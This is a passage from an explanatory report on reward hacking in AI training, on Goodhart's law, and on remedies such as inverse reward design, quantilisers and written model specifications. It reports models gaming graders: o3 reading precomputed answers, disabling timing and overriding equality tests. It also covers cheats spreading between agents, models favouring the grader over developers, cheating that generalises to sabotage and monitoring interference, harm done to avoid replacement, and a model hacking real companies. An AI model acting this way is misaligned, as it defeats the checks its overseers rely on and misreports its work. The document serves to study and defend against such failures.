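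Google informed the three organisations and revised its testing procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular said in August that it was preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely.

Anthropic is also expanding training on impossible tasks, where the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It left early versions of this training out of the final Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In a small comparison, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both versions faced the same test scenarios, so the difference came from training, not from how the testers specified the task. Anthropic suspects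 that reward hacking in flawed training tasks also contributed to the models' willingness to cross boundaries, but it has not found a single root cause.

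## Training AI systems on measurable rewards

Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the 2026 incidents. These tasks used reinforcement learning, a method that makes behaviour more common when it earns a high score, called the reward.

### How a reward changes a model

A developer who wants a model to write working software might proceed as follows.

1. The model attempts a programming task many times. Its attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random.
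2. A grader, usually another program, runs automatic tests on each attempt and gives it a reward, such as 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts with high rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The process repeats over many tasks.

When no program can judge an answer, as with advice or conversation, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then use its prediction as the reward.

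The reward has the same role in training as a target profile in a weapon. The developer wants working software, but the adjustment in step 3 depends only on a number, just as a mine's explosion depends only on weight. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists other common proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and benchmark scores for competence.

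A reward model can contain a proxy that nobody chose. Rogero retells how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned such creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train new models. Eventually, several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively.

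Unlike a mine, training tends to find cases where the proxy differs from the intention, because it keeps any new behaviour that scores well. Suppose that honest attempts at a hard task pass the tests 20 per cent of the time, that one attempt in 1,000 cheats, and that cheating always passes. Suppose also that after each round of training, cheating is as common among all attempts as it was among the previous round's successful ones. The odds of cheating then grow fivefold each round, so cheats make up 11 per cent of attempts after three rounds and 94 per cent after six.

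If honest attempts passed 90 per cent of the time, cheating would need about 66 rounds to reach half of all attempts. Real training moves more gradually, and honest attempts also improve, but the example suggests why hard tasks are more dangerous. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that did not cheat on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 might never show up in a weapon's trials, but it would stay at that rate afterwards, whereas training can turn such a rare fault into the usual behaviour.

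### A reward that leaves something out

A reward can also do harm without any bug or cheating, simply because it omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this with a mathematical model that makes five main assumptions:

- A person values several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is always better.
- Resources are limited, so the attributes eventually compete.
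- The reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The machine keeps raising the reward as far as the limits allow.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes. That would raise the reward, so the state would not be final.

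In a simple case, people value two things, in amounts *a* and *b*, which can total at most 10. The true value is √*a* + √*b*, but the reward counts only *a*.

| *a* | *b* | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The machine can first put the 6 unused units into *a* without reducing *b*, so the reward and the true value rise together. After that, it can increase *a* only by taking from *b*, and the true value falls while the reward keeps rising. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress from 2 to 10. The best outcome, with 5 units of each, has a true value of 4.47 but a lower reward than the last three rows.

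The final state in this example is still better than the starting one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually makes the outcome worse than any given level. Trade-offs between the attributes must become bad enough that a large move in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum value of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough.

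The floor on *b* matters when the true value is √*a* + *b* and *b* can become negative, as it might if users are harmed. Starting from 2 units of each, the true value is 3.41. With a floor of zero, it ends at 3.16. With a floor of −90, the machine pushes *a* to 100 and *b* to −90, and the true value falls to 10 − 90 = −80.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward the system for only two of the four. Whichever two they choose, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

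The theorems do not show when the decline will begin in a real system, or whether training will continue long enough to reach it. A developer who stops early may get only the gains. The conclusion also assumes that the machine can sacrifice the omitted attributes and that nobody revises the reward. Several remedies work by changing one of these conditions.

A longer list of attributes would not solve every problem of this kind. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give some credit for a step towards the goal as well as for the goal. In its main example, an agent that reaches the goal collects a large reward but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. An agent that stops at the intermediate step collects a smaller reward continuously, so its average reward is higher. Even slight credit for the step can therefore produce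 an agent that never reaches the goal.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The military counterparts below come from cases described earlier.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Military counterpart |
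|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for errors that raise the score | A list of the highest-scoring suspects includes a man who was given a militant's old phone |
| Extremal | The proxy worked under ordinary conditions but not under extreme ones | A vehicle recogniser trained at one radar angle fails at a much steeper one |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure, or something linked to it, without improving what it stands for | Recording dead men as combatants by default improves a campaign's figures but not its accuracy |
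| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | A minesweeping crew tows equipment that imitates a ship |

The extremal variant is only a loose match, because nobody was trying to maximise the radar angle. In training, the search for higher scores pushes a model towards unusual behaviour that the developer never considered when choosing the reward.

The regressional variant is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it may do little damage. Suppose each attempt's score is its true value plus a random error, and the value and the error follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Attempts that score 4 then have an average true value of 2, but a higher score still means a better attempt on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as seeming the easiest to beat, since a developer who knows how large the errors usually are can discount high scores accordingly.

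The outcome can be much worse when very large errors are more common than very large true values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, among the highest-scoring attempts, true value can then fall as the score rises. Bugs in a grader may well produce such errors. A real improvement might make a program twice as fast, but a cheat that stops the clock makes it appear almost infinitely fast.

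In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart's law, the closest match to reward hacking is the cobra effect, a form of the adversarial variant. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras to reduce their number, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The officials created the incentive that undermined their goal, as a developer does when rewarding an AI system for passing tests.

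In 2022, the idea that AI models would manipulate their own reward measures was still largely a prediction, but by 2025 models were rewriting the programs that graded them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a model is optimized too far for a reward model's score. It said its experiments were unlikely to capture adversarial effects because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

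### Two kinds of error in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of how well AI models repair software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and the problem counts as solved if the model's repair passes hidden tests. The benchmark is for evaluation, but developers use similar tests as rewards in training.

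OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping those they judged sound. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers later examined each of 138 problems in the benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

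- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests required extra work. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

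A working repair that fails such tests is a false negative. The auditors chose problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4 per cent rate of flawed problems does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16 per cent, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would then score about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which left little room for the benchmark to measure further progress.

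The tests also make the opposite error. METR (2026) recruited maintainers from three of the projects to review repairs by five AI models alongside the original human repairs, and reported that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI repairs that passed the tests. These repairs are false positives if the intended category is code that a project would use.

The projects and their repairs are public, so some of the answers were in the models' training data, which also inflated scores. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about particular problems, and all three reproduced details of the repair or the description that should not have been available to them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a setting memorized from the project's release notes, which the tests required but the description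 did not mention. A memorized repair may work, but it does not show that the model could repair unfamiliar software.

The errors partly hid each other, because a model could pass an unfair test by remembering the answer. Used as a reward, such a test would penalise sound repairs and reinforce whatever helped the model guess or recall the expected repair.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which seemed less affected by prior exposure. Within four months, that test had a related problem. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on it, and the reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful repairs as cases of finding a known solution instead of working one out.

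### Models that cheated on their tests

A benchmark score can be wrong even if no model tries to exploit it, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports models that did try, mostly o3, on software and AI research tasks. Asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the grader's precomputed answer and returned it. It also disabled the mechanism that made the grader's timing accurate. On another task, it replaced the grader's equality test so that any answer counted as correct.

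How often this happened depended on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was about 30 per cent on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the difference may arise because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder. The HCAST figure could be too low, since METR used another model to flag suspicious runs and knew it missed some.

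METR also varied the instructions for one task, with 20 runs of each version.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approach the designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to engage in reward hacking | 70% |
| A statement that the result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

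The difference between 80 and 70 per cent is only two runs and could easily be chance, but clearer instructions did not solve the problem. However, in the Anthropic replays described earlier, a firm instruction stopped Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a website, so wording can matter a great deal for some models and situations.

METR acknowledges that o3 might have treated the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions were welcome, and that it might have recognized the story about Alzheimer's research as fictional. The tests gave o3 no reward. METR thinks that the model learned to cheat in training and continued to do so in tests that resembled its training tasks.

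Anthropic examined how far such habits can spread in a study published in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

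*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* used reinforcement learning without the preparatory documents and found a narrower effect. Its model learned to cheat and sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar settings, but its behaviour otherwise changed little. The documents may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, since they could teach a model to connect cheating with other misconduct. But the experiments also used different models and tasks, so they do not establish how much the documents contributed. Together they suggest that training on a flawed reward can, but does not always, damage behaviour well beyond the original task.

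### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also pick up a cheat without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade them to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

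Some agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where each piece was automatically labeled accepted if it passed the visible tests. The rates below come from separate experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
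| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

In teams that began with an empty record, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, so describing the proxy was enough to make many agents follow it instead of the rule.

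Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted label may act as permission, and a teammate's code supplies a method that works. The evidence supports both. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labeled accepted in the record, but most still copied one that was automatically labeled rejected. In Snook's account of northern Iraq, newcomers similarly learned shortcuts as the normal way to work because nothing had gone wrong.

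The effect had limits. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one. The rate fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

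Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents still cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled as accepted.

The cheating in these experiments spread through what the agents read, while the models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, did not change. It would become a training problem if developers trained new models on the accepted work, but Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting harm. All the tasks involved programming with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

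### Knowing the intention and acting on it

Some early cases of reward hacking look like failures of understanding. In one that Rogero describes, a program with no notion of what a race was for played a boat-racing game by circling to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course. A capable model can usually infer what people mean, so one might expect reward hacking to disappear as models improve.

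Misunderstanding does not fully explain o3's behavior. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it did think its shortcut was acceptable.

A model can have information about the intended category without acting on it. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so if the grader gives full marks to a cheat, training reinforces it even when the model identifies it as a cheat. The model's ability to make that distinction helps the developer only if the reward depends on using it. A landmine would be improved by information about who is a soldier, but a model that cheats despite identifying the cheat already has the information it needs.

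Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested which intentions a model follows when it believes they conflict. They used versions of o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

1. They made two copies of a saved version and trained each on a different set of invented documents.
2. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.
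3. They gave both copies a coding task that required a choice between finishing it and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A late version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. In both cases it mostly did what the grader supposedly rewarded, against the leadership's preference. An earlier version broke the promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively, so what the grader rewarded had much less effect on it. Across 14 coding tests, preference for the grader over users or developers also tended to grow during training.

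The figures show that a model can identify what its developers prefer and still increasingly act on something else as reinforcement learning continues. They come from versions of o3 without the safety training that a company would normally add before release, so the released model may behave differently. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, which supports Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat can have wider effects.

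There is also evidence that models can act on what they understand. Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat 84 times, and each time it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. He suggests that its alignment training may partly explain the result. Greater ability alone does not predict whether a model will cheat. Rogero found that more capable models generally cheated more on two benchmarks, with one company's models as the exception each time, but cheated less on a third.

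Better understanding may make the problem harder to measure. When a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developer. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognised a choice between grader and user as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

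## Ways to keep an AI system from taking a measured goal literally

In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, late versions of o3 did what they believed the grader rewarded, even after learning that the company wanted something else. Developers can change how a system interprets its reward, limit how far it pursues the reward, let it stop and ask, or state the aim better. Most of these methods resemble a military safeguard and share its weaknesses.

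### Reading a reward in the setting where someone wrote it

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to cross a landscape and reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot comes to lava, which she never considered and her reward does not penalise.

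The method assumes that she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour on the map she had in mind.

1. The program considers many possible true aims.
2. It checks how well her reward would have served each aim on the original map. An aim that favours grass becomes unlikely, because her reward kept the robot off it.
3. It keeps the aims that this evidence cannot separate. The original map had no lava, so aims that penalise, ignore or favour lava remain equally likely.
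4. It chooses the route with the best worst-case result across those aims.

Suppose an AI system loses one point for each dirt cell it crosses. A long route crosses ten dirt cells, and a short one crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells.

| What the lava is really worth | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −100 a cell | −204 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +100 a cell | +196 | −10 |

A robot that takes the reward literally scores the short route at −4 and drives into the lava. Averaging the three possibilities also gives −4, so uncertainty alone is not enough. The robot has to plan for the worst case to choose the long route. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that this caution would also make it avoid a field of gold.

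In simulations, this method greatly reduced how often the robot entered lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The program then had to account for routes planned on the sorted map using raw sensor readings, which made it harder to calculate the right level of uncertainty about new terrain. Like Shaya's vehicle recogniser, the classifier had no "unknown" label. The method also fails if the true aim is not among the possibilities considered, and its calculations are slow in complicated settings.

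The military equivalent is to interpret an order in light of the situation it was written for. Someone who knew that Patriot's automatic mode came from a system for use at the edge of space had reason to doubt that it would classify a landing Tornado jet correctly.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how far the system goes to raise it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a system called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts with a trusted source of actions, such as what a person would be likely to do, and ranks those actions by expected reward. It then picks at random from, for example, the top 10 per cent instead of always taking the highest-ranked action.

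*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a misleading reward. A model produces one of three answers:

- a good one, 49 per cent of the time, with a true quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62
- a mediocre one, 49 per cent of the time, with a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48
- a bad one, 2 per cent of the time, with a quality of 0.4 and a reward of 0.64.

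The table applies quantilisers to these figures.

| How the system chooses | Share of bad answers | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the original model does | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| At random from the top 51% | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| At random from the top 10% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Always the highest reward | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Choosing from the top 10 per cent makes any answer at most ten times as likely as before. Taylor's guarantee is that the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of relying on the trusted source. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantiliser would cause one at most once in 100,000.

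The guarantee is weaker over a series of decisions, because the tenfold increases can multiply. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *When to use quantilization* also assumes that the designer may forget some failures when writing the reward, but not mistakes that people often make. Otherwise, the trusted source contains many examples of those mistakes for the quantiliser to pick.

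The ICRC's proposed limits on a weapon's area, running time and targets would keep the weapon within conditions that someone has been able to assess, but would also prevent some useful strikes.

### A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy relative to a trusted policy, an existing way of behaving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it tends to rise and fall with the true aim across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy serves the true aim worse than the trusted policy did.

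In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true aim is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds mean shorter journeys. A system trained only on speed learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never arrived.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how the true aim will change:

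gain in true aim ≥ (1 ÷ *r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)]

Here *r* is the correlation under the trusted policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations under that policy. *D* is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the new behaviour matches the old and rises steeply when the system often does what the trusted policy rarely does. Training the system to increase the bracketed part, instead of the proxy alone, penalises unfamiliar behaviour.

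In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.88. Choosing from the top 51 per cent gives a *D* of 0.96, and the formula guarantees an average quality of at least 0.83. Always taking the highest reward raises *D* to 49 and lowers the guaranteed minimum to 0.37, half the original model's average. A developer could therefore see the danger without measuring the quality of the new system's answers.

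The table gives scores on the true aim in five tests, where higher is better.

| Test | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |
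| Watering tomatoes in a simple game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tests, though in the pandemic simulation it recovered little of the possible improvement. These results use the penalty strength that worked best in each test. A developer who cannot measure the true aim would have to estimate that strength. For the chatbot, the "true" aim was the score of a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on that score because they found that a system could hack it too.

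What the penalty compares also matters. Chatbot developers usually penalise differences in individual actions. In the insulin simulation, a system that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the trusted policy by that measure, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty detected the change because it compares how often each situation arises.

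### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

For a language model, the trusted policy is usually another model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting how far a system departs from the imitator may not keep it close to how those people would behave. A careful imitator cannot rule out behaviour just because it has not seen it, especially simple behaviour in a new situation, so it gives that behaviour a small probability, which training can then exploit.

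They tested this by training a model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive feeling in a simulated student's replies. They capped how far the model could depart from the imitation in total over each conversation. With the looser cap, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The scoring program rated the student's silence as neutral, and continuing the silence used almost none of the permitted departure. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching in 89 per cent of comparisons.

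Cohen and colleagues' cap was stricter than the penalty chatbot developers normally use, but both measure departure by KL divergence, which rises more slowly for rare behaviour than the measure Laidlaw and colleagues prefer. The steeper measure might have deterred the silence, but neither paper tests this.

A system trained to imitate people can also learn their mistakes. One trained to imitate the AWACS controllers over northern Iraq would have learned to leave helicopters with the wrong controller, because that was normal practice.

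### Stopping and asking

Cohen and colleagues also describe an imitator that can ask for help, which is its counterpart to IFF's "unknown" class. It keeps every plausible model of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. Suppose one model gives a 70 per cent chance that the person would continue and a 30 per cent chance that they would stop, while another gives 40 and 60 per cent. The imitator then continues 40 per cent of the time, stops 30 per cent of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30 per cent.

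If the cautious imitator keeps an accurate model of the person among its candidates, limiting how far the AI system departs from the imitator is at least as strict as limiting how far it departs from what the person would do. Cohen and colleagues summarise the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". But nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a large model. Training several models and watching for disagreement might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this method where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

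*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a simpler form of caution to systems that generate many answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. The method lowers an answer's score when the reward estimate is uncertain. This makes an odd answer less likely to be chosen, but the system doesn't ask a person about it.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version of inverse reward design in which the system asks the user about situations where its estimate of the aim is most uncertain. The robot could then ask about the lava and would not have to avoid gold.

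Asking a person for guidance can become unworkable if the system asks too often. The cautious imitator asks less often as it learns, but the proven limit on its questions is loose. A system that asked with a probability of 1/√*t* at step *t* would stay within that limit, yet it would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and never stop entirely. A person answering that many may start approving them automatically, as the officers who reviewed Lavender's names reportedly did.

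An AI system also needs a workable way to stop. The crew of the *Vincennes* labelled Flight 655 "unknown-assumed enemy", which removed most of the benefit of having an unknown class. A Patriot crew with a minute or less to decide had little chance to ask anyone. Most AI agents don't face that time pressure, and Anthropic's research model always stopped pursuing its unreachable target once it had a working way to stop.

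### More measures and closer ones

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a case that resembles the two-test rule for coalition pilots in 1991. Two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain on the original map. In the new setting, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The designer's reward happened to rely on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well on the original map, so the cautious robot went only to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

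As with IFF, a second test helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. Training makes this harder because it rewards any behaviour that passes both. When o3 replaced a grader's equality test so that every answer counted as correct, ten more tests using the same function would also have passed. Separate programs that the model cannot edit would be safer, but they could still miss the same cases if one person wrote them all.

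A developer can also replace a measure with one closer to the intended goal. METR had found that maintainers would reject many repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, made the maintainer's decision the standard for a new benchmark from the software company Cognition. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent repairs a real fault in an open-source project, and its code is then checked against hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers. The criteria include whether the change breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

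When Cognition launched the benchmark in June 2026, the best model scored 51.8 per cent on its largest set of 150 tasks, so models were still far from reliably meeting the maintainers' standard. The criteria are a better proxy for the maintainer's judgement than tests alone, but they are still a proxy. If developers used them as a reward, training would favour code that met the list even if the maintainer would have noticed a problem it left out.

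### Writing down what the developer wants

Some companies describe the intended behaviour in ordinary language and train models on the description. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models' values and conduct, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. These documents resemble rules of engagement because they cover many situations in general terms and leave the reader to apply them.

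Models now follow these documents fairly well in tests. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's text into 205 testable statements and uses another AI system to try to get models to violate them. The violation rate fell from 15.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that compliance with OpenAI's document rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their 596 prompts cover everyday situations, not attempts to trick the model, and some of the rise may reflect changes to the document since OpenAI trained the older models. The two studies used different tests, so their figures do not show which company's models comply better.

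In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show why examples of good behaviour may not be enough to guide a model in unforeseen cases. They first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by attachment to America. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy later favoured cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

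The researchers then tested the method in safety scenarios where an AI agent learns that a company may replace it and can prevent this by doing harm. Training the models on text about the intended principles before training them on ordinary conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. The conversations involved no such agents, so the models had applied the principles to a new kind of situation.

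*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour worked better than only showing it examples. Training on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the model simply behaved well, reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding explanations of the model's values reduced it to about 3 per cent. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better on a broader assessment. The fixed drills of Patriot crews had a similar weakness to training on near-copies of the test.

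Such documents do not always help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment with 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well. Training on them improved a model's answers to questions like those in the documents, but had no clear effect on how it acted as an agent. The documents described good behaviour in particular scenarios instead of teaching the model its own specification, and OpenAI left out the usual safety training. Either difference might explain why Li and colleagues got a better result. Anthropic has also continued to find harmful behaviour in new simulated settings, despite its progress on the original tests.

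Models are less dependable outside the areas that safety training covers. *TenetBench* (2026) tested 14 models against professional codes of ethics in Russian. Their answers avoided conflict with the code in 61 per cent of cases about confidential information, which general safety training also covers, but in only 28 per cent of other cases.

The main weakness of written specifications is that someone has to interpret them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve its costs. Twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. When three AI judges used OpenAI's specification to decide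 whether answers complied, each pair agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. The ICRC and Sari, both experts, similarly disagree about how to interpret a single treaty article.

Training turns such a document of principles back into a measurement, because a grader has to score each answer against it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or are vague, the people and programs that rank answers gain considerable discretion. The model then learns their interpretation, which may differ from what the document's writers meant.

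In Li and colleagues' experiments, one model trained on bare rules reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12 per cent, and explaining the reasons for the existing rules reduced it to 2 per cent.
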